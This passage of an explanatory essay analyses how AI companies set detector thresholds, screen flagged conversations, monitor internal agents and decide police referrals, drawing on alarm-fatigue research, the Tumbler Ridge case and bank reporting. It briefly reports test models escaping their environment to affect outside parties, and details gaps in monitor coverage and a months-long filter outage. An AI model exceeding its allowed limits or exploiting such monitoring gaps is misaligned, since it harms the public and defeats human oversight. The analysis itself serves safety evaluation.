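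Nurses also keep responding to alarms that are mostly false. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a 2020 review, reports that up to 85–99% of intensive care alarms are false or clinically insignificant, and estimates that nurses spend 35% of their working time responding to alarms. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 nurses at a German hospital, those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more fatigue than those who worked fewer. This is weak evidence against an effect, because the sample was small and days worked only roughly measure exposure to false alarms. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have not established how strongly alarm load affects fatigue or agreed on how to measure fatigue.

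False alarms probably do reduce responses, by an amount that depends on how easily people can check an alarm and what else they have to do. A content reviewer can read the flagged conversation, so the job is more like a controller's than that of a student in Bliss's experiment. But there is no published figure for how attentive a company's reviewers will be when 999 out of 1,000 flags are false, so the company has to measure this itself.

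### Limits in the process industry

Refineries and chemical plants have gone further than hospitals in setting numeric limits on alarms, partly because of an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. Lightning disturbed the plant, and operators kept parts of it running for about five hours. A valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up until a pipe failed and released about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons. The explosion injured 26 people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive reported that the two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every two and a half seconds.

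The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association published its alarm guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. For normal operation, the guide lists an average of one alarm every ten minutes per operator as very likely to be acceptable and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. According to the guide, in the ten minutes after something goes badly wrong, an operator should be able to manage up to 10 alarms, will find 20 to 100 hard to cope with, and can't reasonably handle more than 100, which is well below the number each of the two men at Milford Haven had.

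ISA-18.2, which the International Society of Automation first issued in 2009, has similar limits. About 150 alarms a day per operator position is very likely to be acceptable, and about 300 is the maximum manageable. By this standard, the San Francisco intensive-care units were overloaded, since a nurse position covering two beds would receive about 374 audible alarms a day.

In the running example, the detector raises about 100,000 alarms a day. At 150 alarms a day per position, the company would need 667 positions, staffed around the clock. This comparison is too strict, because a plant operator also has to run the plant, while a reviewer only handles alarms. The industrial limits are also based more on operators' experience than on controlled experiments. However, AI companies could copy the practice of starting from what one person can handle and requiring designers to reduce the number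 of alarms to fit.

### Effective sensitivity

For harms that need a human response, a detector's own sensitivity overstates how much harm the company stops. The relevant figure is

$$\text{effective sensitivity} = \text{detector's sensitivity} \times \text{chance that a person responds}$$

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a precision of 25%, and its reviewers, like most of Bliss's students, match their response rate to the precision. They respond to a quarter of the alarms, so effective sensitivity is about 24%. If the company raises the alert threshold so that sensitivity falls to 70% and precision rises to 75%, effective sensitivity increases to about 53%. The company then catches more than twice as many harmful cases, even though the detector misses six times as many as before.

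In the running example, time is a more obvious limit than trust. Suppose the company has 100 reviewers who can each open 100 flagged conversations a day, in no particular order. The table uses the same bell curves as before and a base rate of 1 in 1 million.

| False positive rate | Detector's sensitivity | Alarms a day | Share opened | Effective sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 1,000,000 | 1% | 1% |
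| 0.1% | 90% | 100,000 | 10% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 74% | 10,000 | 99% | 74% |
| 0.001% | 54% | 1,000 | 100% | 54% |

The best threshold flags as many conversations as reviewers can read in a day. If the detector flags ten times that many, reviewers find 9 harmful conversations a day instead of 74. If the true base rate is 1 in 100 million, the percentage of harmful conversations found at each threshold hardly changes, but reviewers would read 10,000 conversations a day and find, on average, less than one that was harmful.

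Reviewers could avoid most of this loss by opening the highest-scoring conversations first. They would then read about the same 10,000 conversations whether the false positive rate was 0.01% or 0.1%, and leave the other 90,000 alarms unread. So a company that ranks its queue loses little by setting the threshold too low, though it gains nothing either. Ranking doesn't help when a reviewer opens a harmful conversation and fails to recognise it. This is a real danger because, even at the best threshold in the table, only about one in 136 of the conversations they open is harmful.

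### Two-stage screening

A second detector can remove most false alarms before they reach a person. Suppose it keeps 95% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones. At a base rate of 1 in 1 million, the first detector flags 90 harmful and about 100,000 harmless conversations a day, and the second passes on about 86 of the harmful ones and 1,000 of the harmless ones. Precision rises from 0.09% to about 7.9%, and the reviewers can easily open all 1,086. Effective sensitivity is about 86%, which is higher than at any single threshold in the table.

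If the two detectors make many of the same mistakes, the second might instead pass on 20% of the first one's false alarms. Reviewers would then receive about 20,000 conversations a day, with a precision of 0.4%. If they opened half of them in no particular order, effective sensitivity would be about 43%. The company would have done better to raise the threshold on its first detector and save the cost of the second.

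At a base rate of 1 in 100 million, even the better of these two systems has a precision of about 0.09%, the same as the first stage alone at the higher base rate.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether different classifiers make the same mistakes. It compared a probe, which reads the protected model's internal activity, with text classifiers, which are separate language models that read the conversation. On about 7,000 attempts to get dangerous weapons information, two text classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with a text classifier's. Combining the probe with one text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers, even though the second pair used more compute.

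That is a good reason to build the two stages from different kinds of evidence. But the comparison covers attacks, so it mainly shows that the two detectors miss different harmful conversations. The reviewers' workload depends instead on whether the detectors wrongly flag different harmless ones.

### Constitutional Classifiers in live use

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are detectors trained on examples generated from a written set of rules. They block answers automatically, so their false alarms affect customers instead of reviewers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, so the estimate is based on only about 19 extra refusals. That version also increased computation by 23.7%.

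The probe that screens all traffic in the 2026 system needs almost no extra computation, because the model has already done most of it in writing its answer. Its developers also trained it on scores averaged over a run of text so that one odd word does not trigger it, much like a delay on a hospital monitor. Over the month of live traffic that produced the 0.05% refusal rate, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier. This second stage flagged about 1 in 110 of the exchanges it received, close to the 1% in the favourable example above. Screening takes about 1% extra computing power, according to Anthropic.

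Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. Costs are shown relative to the earlier design, which is set to 100. The last column counts attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Queries refused | Serious attacks found per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
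| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two stages, both text classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The final design's biggest improvement is its lower computing cost. Anthropic describes its refusal rate as 87% lower than the original system's, but that comparison relies on the small 2025 sample. The rate is about a third lower than that of the separate classifiers in the table, and slightly higher than the rates of the two designs before it.

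The improvement in security is also less certain than it looks from the last column, because testers found only 13, 2, 5 and 1 serious attacks. If the final design were no safer than the first, their 198,000 attempts against it would have produced between three and four serious attacks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none.

A company can also make each false alarm less disruptive. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions. It sent the blocked questions to a less capable model, so most users still got an answer. This let the company release the model for other uses while it worked on a more precise classifier. In August 2026, an update reduced the number of diverted biology questions by about 85%. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally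 triggers on harmful content, but it gives no figure for misses, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from a better detector and how much from a higher threshold.

### Fifty cases a week

Anthropic uses Claude models to monitor the AI agents that write code and run experiments inside the company. The models read records of the agents' work and flag suspicious behaviour. A second stage filters out common false positives and summarises the rest. Researchers manually review on the order of 50 cases a week, according to the company's August 2026 risk report, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

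Fifty is few enough for people to read carefully, and far below any industrial limit. According to thezvi, the second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true positives.

Precision alone would not reveal a loss like that. With the same reduction, the running example would still have about 540 false alarms a day. If the second stage also dropped half of the 90 true alarms, precision would be 7.7%, almost the same as the 7.9% of the better system described earlier, but the company would catch 45 harmful conversations a day instead of 86. To detect the loss, the company would have to check a sample of what the second stage discards, or feed in known harmful cases and count how many reach a person.

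### When the detector is not running

Effective sensitivity also depends on a third factor, the share of harmful cases that reach the detector. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within the first hour, before the patient had the blood test that Epic's second model needs for a reliable score. Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded these patients when they calculated the model's 60% sensitivity. Including them would lower it to about 42%.

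Anthropic's internal monitoring has similar gaps, partly by design. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the monitors cover all of the extended reasoning from the most common agent tools, 25% of potentially impactful actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use, and about 0.02% of everything else. If an agent takes ten harmful actions and the monitor samples each independently, a 25% rate gives about a 94% chance of reading at least one. At 0.2%, the chance is about 2%, however good the monitor is. Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has expanded this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

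A one-off search can also have gaps. In 2026 Anthropic searched its records for cases in which models under test had gone beyond their test environment and affected outside parties over the internet. The first search found three incidents. Staff preparing transcripts for an outside evaluator then noticed that the search had left some out, and a scan of those found a fourth incident. Lowering the threshold on the original set would not have found it, because the missing transcripts were not in that set. Anthropic then ran a two-stage search of about 481 million transcripts, in which a simple scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access and Claude reviewed those. Two-stage screening worked on this very rare event, finding the same four incidents again, or about one per 120 million transcripts, which is close to the lower base rate in the running example.

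The largest known gap in filtering lasted 11 months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many without checks that could stop even the less capable attackers.

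The cause was a setting meant for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging of flags. Effective sensitivity on this traffic was therefore zero at any alert threshold. The missing logs made the failure hard to notice, since a detector that isn't running raises no more alarms than one that finds nothing wrong. A company can tell the two apart by regularly testing every route to the model with cases that should trigger an alarm.

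When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate safety testing, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the safety-testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

This is fairly reassuring, but the review was probably much less sensitive than the filters would have been. At the 0.05% rate of the 2026 classifiers, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,500 refusals, more than 50 times the number of transcripts the review flagged. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, because one transcript can contain many exchanges and contractors don't behave like ordinary users. The review also came too late to block anything. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased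 real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. It still raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February 2026 from very low to low, and it now thinks it more likely that it has other gaps of this kind it doesn't know about.

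## When should an AI company report a user to the police?

A reviewer who confirms that a flagged conversation is harmful can ban the user, but a ban doesn't stop someone who is planning to hurt people. To stop them, the company has to tell the police. A false report does more damage than wrongly refusing to answer a question, because it can get an innocent person jailed. In June 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to report a user who later killed eight people.

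### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in British Columbia who had been discussing gun violence. Human reviewers considered whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer it, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning", its vice-president of global policy later wrote to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026).

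On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed two family members at home, then killed five children and one adult at a school in the small town of Tumbler Ridge before dying by suicide. When the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second ChatGPT account that it had failed to connect to the banned one.

In a letter dated 26 February, O'Leary told the Canadian government that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, to allow for users who may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack to ChatGPT. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June. OpenAI had begun revising the criteria "several months ago", apparently before the shooting, but it does not seem to have reviewed its earlier bans in time. In March, Canada's AI minister asked it for a similar review, covering every message it had flagged in the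 past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 21 September 2026 over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) counts 37 earlier Tumbler Ridge cases in the same court. The province alleges that OpenAI's safety staff recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders overruled them. It bases this allegation on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

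The legal argument starts from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California ruling that a therapist who should recognise a patient as seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. No court has yet applied that duty to an AI company or tested the province's factual claims. OpenAI wants the cases heard in Canada.

Outsiders can't judge how alarming the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats were. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

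### Lowering the threshold for a referral

In June 2025, OpenAI's detector flagged the account, and the flag reached a person. The miss happened at the last stage, when people decided what to do with a case they had already read. A lower alert threshold on the automated system would therefore not have changed the outcome, although O'Leary also promised to reassess those thresholds periodically.

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff then review it in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. A small share of cases goes to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police when it sees "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

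Requiring a stated target, means and timing sets a very high threshold at this last stage. Someone who gives a chatbot all three is far more likely to be planning an attack than someone who only dwells on violence, so reports that meet the requirement would rarely be false alarms. But many attackers will never type a date. Without the requirement, OpenAI can refer more people who are planning attacks, but also more people who would never have hurt anyone.

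OpenAI also brought in mental health and behavioural experts to assess difficult cases. Better judgement can catch more real threats without adding false reports, so this change improves the detector rather than lowering the threshold. Because OpenAI made both changes, it would be unclear which one caused a later rise in successful referrals.

The value of the looser criteria depends on the referrals they add. Suppose the old criteria would have produced 100 referrals in a quarter, 20 of them about real plans, and the new ones produce 200, 22 of them about real plans. The new criteria's overall precision is 11%, or about eight wrongful reports for every real plan. But only two of the extra 100 referrals are about real plans, which is 49 wrongful reports for each. Under the cost-ratio rule, the change was worth making only if a miss is at least 49 times as bad as a wrongful report.

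### Two hundred referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, and that these were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo (2026) quotes the announcement in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* and points out that OpenAI gave little other information. Two hundred referrals in a quarter is slightly more than two a day. According to O'Leary's letter, OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so it referred roughly one in a million, or fewer, over the quarter.

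Not much else follows from the announcement, as the table shows.

| Figure | What it would help to show | In OpenAI's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts flagged automatically | Reviewers' workload | No |
| Accounts that people reviewed | How selective each stage is | No |
| Referrals to police | Burden on police | Over 200 |
| Referrals in earlier quarters | Effect of the new criteria | No |
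| Referrals in which police found a real danger | Precision | No |
| Attackers whom OpenAI never referred | Sensitivity | No |

OpenAI linked to two news stories as support, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI reported the farmer to the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

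If those 54 days were continuous, they began around 20 June, so this referral was probably not one of the 200 that OpenAI made between July and September. We also can't yet count it as a correct referral.

Even with full access to police files, a company would find it hard to measure the precision of its referrals, because when police step in early, nobody finds out whether the person would have gone on to harm anyone. The company could count cases in which police found a weapon, a written plan or grounds for a charge, but each definition would give a different precision.

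OpenAI has promised to publish "relevant data" in a Community Safety Report in early 2027, but has not said which data. The most useful data would be the number of referrals that the old criteria would have excluded and what the police found in those cases. The review that Canada's minister asked for could provide similar data for past cases.

### What one miss can and can't show

The Tumbler Ridge case shows that OpenAI's 2025 criteria could miss a killer. Almost any criteria could, even the best, because only reporting everyone would rule out misses. To judge whether the threshold was too high, we would need to know how many equally worrying accounts OpenAI banned without a referral, and how many of their owners then harmed no one.

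If the owner of one of 1,000 such accounts became a killer, referring them all would have meant 999 wrongful reports for a chance to prevent one attack. With 100,000 accounts, it would have meant 99,999 wrongful reports. The news coverage would be the same in both cases, because an account whose owner hurts nobody doesn't make the news. In *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, Edelson PC, a law firm that has brought two other death cases against OpenAI, asks how many other situations of this kind the company has known about. The firm suspects that OpenAI buried them. The number matters just as much if most of those situations led to no harm.

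O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the account is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because everyone who made that judgement knew what the user had gone on to do. A fairer test would be to mix the account's 2025 conversations with those of similar users and give them to reviewers who did not know the case. The reviewers might refer the account, but they might also refer half of the others.

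The shooting does provide some evidence of how much harm a miss can cause. Besides the eight deaths, British Columbia's complaint lists the emergency response, mental health care, the demolition of the school and the building of a new one. A company that had assumed a typical miss would lead to one death should now raise its estimate, but not eightfold, because the cost-ratio rule uses an average over all misses. If one missed attacker in 20 kills eight people and the others kill one each, the average is 1.35 deaths per miss.

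Only the harm that a referral would have prevented should count. Let *e* be the chance that police, once told, would stop the attack. The company should then refer a user when the probability *p* of an attack satisfies

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + e\,C_{FN}}$$

If a missed attack is again 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for reporting a user rises from about a 0.01% chance of an attack, when police would always stop it, to about 0.04%, when they would stop only one attack in four.

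Nobody knows what *e* was in June 2025, more than seven months before the shooting. OpenAI argues that the lawsuits should be moved partly because the police officers, mental health workers and school officials who could give evidence on causation are in British Columbia, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026).

### Child-safety reports

OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children from January to June 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. That is about 700 a day, more than 300 times the rate of its police referrals for violence.

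US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know about it. That material already exists, and a reviewer can check it by looking at it. A referral for violence depends on predicting what somebody will do next, and the company decides for itself how sure it has to be. The gap between the two kinds of report therefore doesn't mean that OpenAI neglects violence, or that child abuse is 300 times as common among its users.

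The reports also pass through the national centre, which reviews them before sending them to police. The number of reports can exceed the number of people reported. According to OpenAI's child-safety report for the first half of 2025, the company may file several reports about one user or one image, and the total includes follow-up reports. The centre can handle that volume because it exists to receive such reports, which puts it in a very different position from a local police force that has to decide tonight whether to visit someone's home.

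### Who wants more reporting, and who doesn't

The Government of British Columbia (2026) wants Canada-wide standards with "clear reporting thresholds" for credible risks. The province's premier, David Eby, has called it unacceptable for companies to decide on their own whether to report, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic. Some OpenAI staff have also objected to how the company handles such cases, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures* (2026).

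When a company fails to report a user who then harms someone, the victims and the public suffer most of the damage. If it does report users, it risks losing customers. A company that considers only its own interests will therefore set its reporting threshold too high, unless lawsuits or regulators make failures to report expensive for it.

The civil liberties lawyer Jenin Younes accepts that chatbots may make mass killings easier to carry out, but she told Al Jazeera that forcing companies to build a surveillance system is "probably a bridge too far". In the same article, *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), which the Grenada Chronicle republished, the Oxford AI safety researcher Fazl Barez says that current models can't reliably tell whether a conversation is hypothetical or likely to lead to harm. If the threshold is too low, a company could report a novelist who is working out a murder plot.

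The article also describes a report that Anthropic made to San Francisco police in August 2026. A user had allegedly claimed to own an AR-15 rifle and to have the company's chief executive "in his sights". He told a newspaper that he was joking, and police neither charged nor detained him. If that was a false alarm, it did him fairly little harm, whereas the Brazilian farmer, if he is innocent, lost 54 days of freedom because of one. A company that assigns a single number to the harm of a wrongful report has to average over outcomes as different as these, and they depend heavily on which police force receives the report.

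Younes's objection applies most strongly to companies that don't yet scan conversations. OpenAI already does, so it only has to decide what to do with what it finds. A law could require companies to report credible threats they know about but not to search for them, as US law does for child abuse images. That would answer much of the objection, but it would favour companies that avoid searching.

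### Defensive over-reporting

If British Columbia wins, failing to report a dangerous user will cost OpenAI more, while a wrongful report will cost it no more than before. US banks have faced a similar imbalance for decades. They must report suspicious transfers, and regulators fine them for failing to report money laundering but not for reporting innocent customers. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models what happens when the fines get too high.

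In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transfer and receive an imperfect signal of whether it is laundering. It then decides whether to file a report. The government investigates, and fines the bank if it uncovers laundering that the bank did not report. Let β₀ be the chance that an innocent-looking transfer is really laundering, *I*₀ the chance that investigators discover the truth about an unreported transfer, *F* the fine and *c* the cost of filing. The bank will report even innocent-looking transfers when

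$$\beta_0 \, I_0 \, F > c$$

As an invented example, suppose 1% of a bank's transfers are laundering and its signal is right 90% of the time. If the bank reports only the suspicious transfers, its reports have a precision of about 8%, and about 1 in 900 of the remaining transfers is laundering. Suppose also that each report costs $100 to file and that investigators uncover the truth about 1% of unreported transfers. Once the fine exceeds about $8.9 million, reporting everything is cheaper for the bank. Precision then drops to 1%, the same as the base rate, and a report no longer gives the police any information.

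A fine that high is worse for society than no fine, because investigators catch the same number of launderers as they would without any reports, and the bank has still paid for the monitoring and paperwork. If the fine is too low, the bank doesn't monitor. In the same example, with monitoring at $10 a transfer, that happens when the fine is below about $230,000.

Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report, so that false alarms would cost the bank money. Surprisingly, Takáts also finds that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. The government then investigates harder and is more likely to discover any given miss, so a smaller fine gives the bank the same incentive.

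Figures from real banks are roughly what we would expect from the model. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey of 19 of the trade group's member banks, found that they reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of those reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. If 4% of all the reports from the 19 banks did, there would have been about one follow-up for every 625 alerts, though the overall rate may differ from the median.

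The institute represents banks that would like to file fewer reports, and a follow-up inquiry is a poor measure of usefulness because investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank. According to ABA Banking Journal, more than 87% of the cases that US tax investigators recommended for prosecution over two recent years had a related bank filing. This doesn't conflict with the 4%, because the 4% is a share of reports, which resembles precision, and the 87% is a share of criminal cases, which resembles sensitivity. The 87% also includes routine reports of large cash transactions, of which banks file about 20 million a year, so a match doesn't always mean the bank suspected anything.

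Pressure on banks does not always produce worse reports. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks before and after inspections. The inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not limited to low-quality ones.

### Where the comparison with banks fails

The 19 banks each filed an average of about 92 suspicious activity reports a day, compared with about two referrals a day from OpenAI. OpenAI's reports alone could not yet plausibly cause alarm fatigue among police. That could change if every AI company lowered its threshold, and fatigue would set in at a lower volume than in banking because a report of imminent violence can't wait in a queue for months.

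An AI company can also tell the police more than a bank can. Takáts assumes that a bank can't fit everything it knows into a short report, and that nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew. A chatbot company can send the conversation itself and let the police judge how serious it is, provided that it sends both sides. The logs also remain available, so a court can check whether the decision was reasonable given what the reviewers saw.

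False reports also hurt the AI company, because users who fear a visit from the police may switch to a competitor or run a model on their own computer, where nobody monitors them. The risk of losing users discourages excessive reporting, a little like Takáts's reporting fee, but the users who leave may include some of the people the company would most want to notice.

AI companies are more likely than banks to over-report because their failures to report are more likely to be discovered. Most unreported money laundering never comes to light, but a mass shooting always does, and police and journalists will then look for the killer's chat history. In the bank example, if investigators uncovered every miss instead of 1% of them, the fine at which the bank starts to report everything would fall from $8.9 million to about $89,000.

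Almost all conversations are plainly harmless, so no AI company will report every one, but companies will feel pressure to report borderline cases. Suppose a reviewer is assessing a user who has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone, and the company expects to pay $10 million if that happens. Staying silent costs the company $1,000 on average, so it will report the user if doing so costs it less than that, however much the report harms the user.

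A court could weaken this incentive by holding companies liable for unreasonable decisions instead of for every attack they failed to predict. The *Tarasoff* court took a similar approach when it held therapists to the standards of their profession. AI companies have no agreed professional standard for referrals, and a good one would be hard to write until the outcomes of past referrals are published.

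## Can the base rate be measured from live use?

If police told OpenAI what became of its referrals, the company would learn how many of the users it reported were dangerous. It would still know little about the dangerous users it never noticed, who also count toward the base rate. A company can measure a harm that occurs in one conversation in a thousand by reading a random sample. For much rarer harms, it can count the cases its detector flags, but a random sample will almost never include the ones the detector misses.

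### Correcting the flagged share

The cheapest estimate starts from the share of conversations that the detector flags. Some of those flags are false, and some harmful conversations go unflagged. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for both errors in 1978, for screening tests in medicine. If *q* is the flagged share, then *q* = *s*π + *f*(1 − π), and solving for the base rate gives

$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

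This works well for a common disease and a well-tested screening method. In the running example, however, if the detector flags 0.1001% of conversations and has a sensitivity of 90%, the estimate depends almost entirely on the fourth decimal place of the assumed false positive rate.

| Assumed false positive rate | Estimated base rate |
|---|---|
| 0.0999% | 2.2 in 1 million |
| 0.1000% | 1.1 in 1 million |
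| 0.1002% | −1.1 in 1 million |

A negative base rate is impossible, so the last row only means that the assumed false positive rate doesn't fit the data. To get the standard error of the estimate down to half a case per million, the company would have to measure the false positive rate on about 5 billion conversations that it knows to be harmless. It can't assume that ordinary traffic is harmless, as it could when capping the false positive rate, because the measured rate would then equal the flagged share and the formula would give a base rate of zero.

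The same thing happens with much more common conditions when the validation sample is small. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of pregnant women in East Africa as an example. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 women, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the test had given one false positive among 32 people without HIV. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If none of those 32 people had tested positive, the estimate would have been 5.7%, and if two had, it would have been below zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of AI recommendations, the false positive rate for one film catalogue was based on only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected figures were negative.

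Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies the correction for AI models that grade other models' answers and recommends first checking the denominator, *s* − *f*, because a small one magnifies every error. This check isn't enough for rare harms. The detector in the running example has a denominator of 0.899, close to the maximum of 1, but its corrected base rate is still useless because the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers.

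Fiedler also shows that a judge's error rates may not carry over from one model to another. On biology questions, the same AI judge had a denominator of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. A company that releases a new model every few months would therefore have to remeasure its detector's error rates for each one.

### Reading the flags

A company can avoid most of this trouble by having people read a random sample of the flagged conversations. This measures the precision directly, and the base rate is the share of conversations flagged times the precision, divided by the sensitivity. The 100 reviewers in the earlier example, who read 10,000 flagged conversations a day, would expect to find 9 harmful ones a day at a base rate of 1 in 1 million and about one every 11 days at 1 in 100 million, so the company could tell the two rates apart within a day or two.

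That assumes the reviewers make no mistakes. If they wrongly confirm 1 in 1,000 of the harmless conversations they read, they will report about 10 false cases a day at either base rate, and the rarer harm will look like the more common one. But a second, more careful reading of 10 or 20 cases a day takes little work, so the problem is manageable.

The detector's sensitivity is harder to measure. If the detector catches 45% of harm instead of the assumed 90%, the true base rate is twice the estimate. Testers can estimate sensitivity by planting harmful conversations and counting how many the system catches. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parental alerts arrived.

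According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese report based on Reuters, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too early. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations ever triggered an alert. Sensitivity may therefore differ greatly between new and old accounts, and a company that plants tests on only one kind will get the wrong average. Planted tests also can't include kinds of harm that nobody has thought of.

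### Sampling below the threshold

The direct way to look for misses is to read conversations that the detector did not flag. At a base rate of 1 in 1 million, about 1 in 10 million unflagged conversations is harmful, so a random sample of 1 million contains 0.1 missed cases on average. At a base rate of 1 in 100 million, the same size sample contains 0.001.

Pinterest has a better method for measuring how often its users see posts that break its rules, described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). Each day the system draws a sample in which a post's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score, and a language model labels the sampled posts. To correct for the uneven sampling, the system divides each post's weight by its chance of selection, so a post with ten times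 the usual chance counts a tenth as much. Sampling this way yielded 6 to 11 times as many violating posts as sampling by views alone, for the same number of labels.

Suppose the company in the running example uses a two-group version of the method. With the bell curves used earlier and a base rate of 1 in 1 million, the detector misses 10 harmful conversations a day. About 8 of them are among the 900,000 conversations that score just below the alert threshold. The company reads 500,000 of those 900,000 and 500,000 of the rest.

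| Score | Conversations a day | Missed cases | Expected finds | Each find counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 900,000 | 8 | 4.4 | 1.8 cases |
| Lower | 99 million | 2 | 0.01 | 198 cases |

The company now finds more than four missed cases a day instead of 0.1. But on about 99 days in 100 it finds nothing in the lower group and estimates that it is missing about 8 cases. On the remaining day it finds one, and the estimate jumps to about 206. The long-run average is the correct 10, but the company would need years of data to see it. Making selection depend more strongly on the scores can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, making the chance of selection proportional to the fourth power of the score produced a confidence interval nearly three times as wide as making it proportional to the score itself did, because a few heavily weighted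 posts dominated the result. The base rate in that simulation was about 0.5%, some 5,000 times as high as 1 in 1 million.

This relies on missed cases scoring nearly high enough to trigger an alarm. If attackers found a way of writing that the detector scored like ordinary chat, all 100 harmful conversations a day could be in the lower group. The company would then expect to find one every two days, and would have about a 60% chance of finding none on any given day. At a base rate of 1 in 100 million, it would expect to find one roughly every 200 days. Sampling would also miss harm that doesn't show in any single conversation, such as a plan that someone splits between several accounts.

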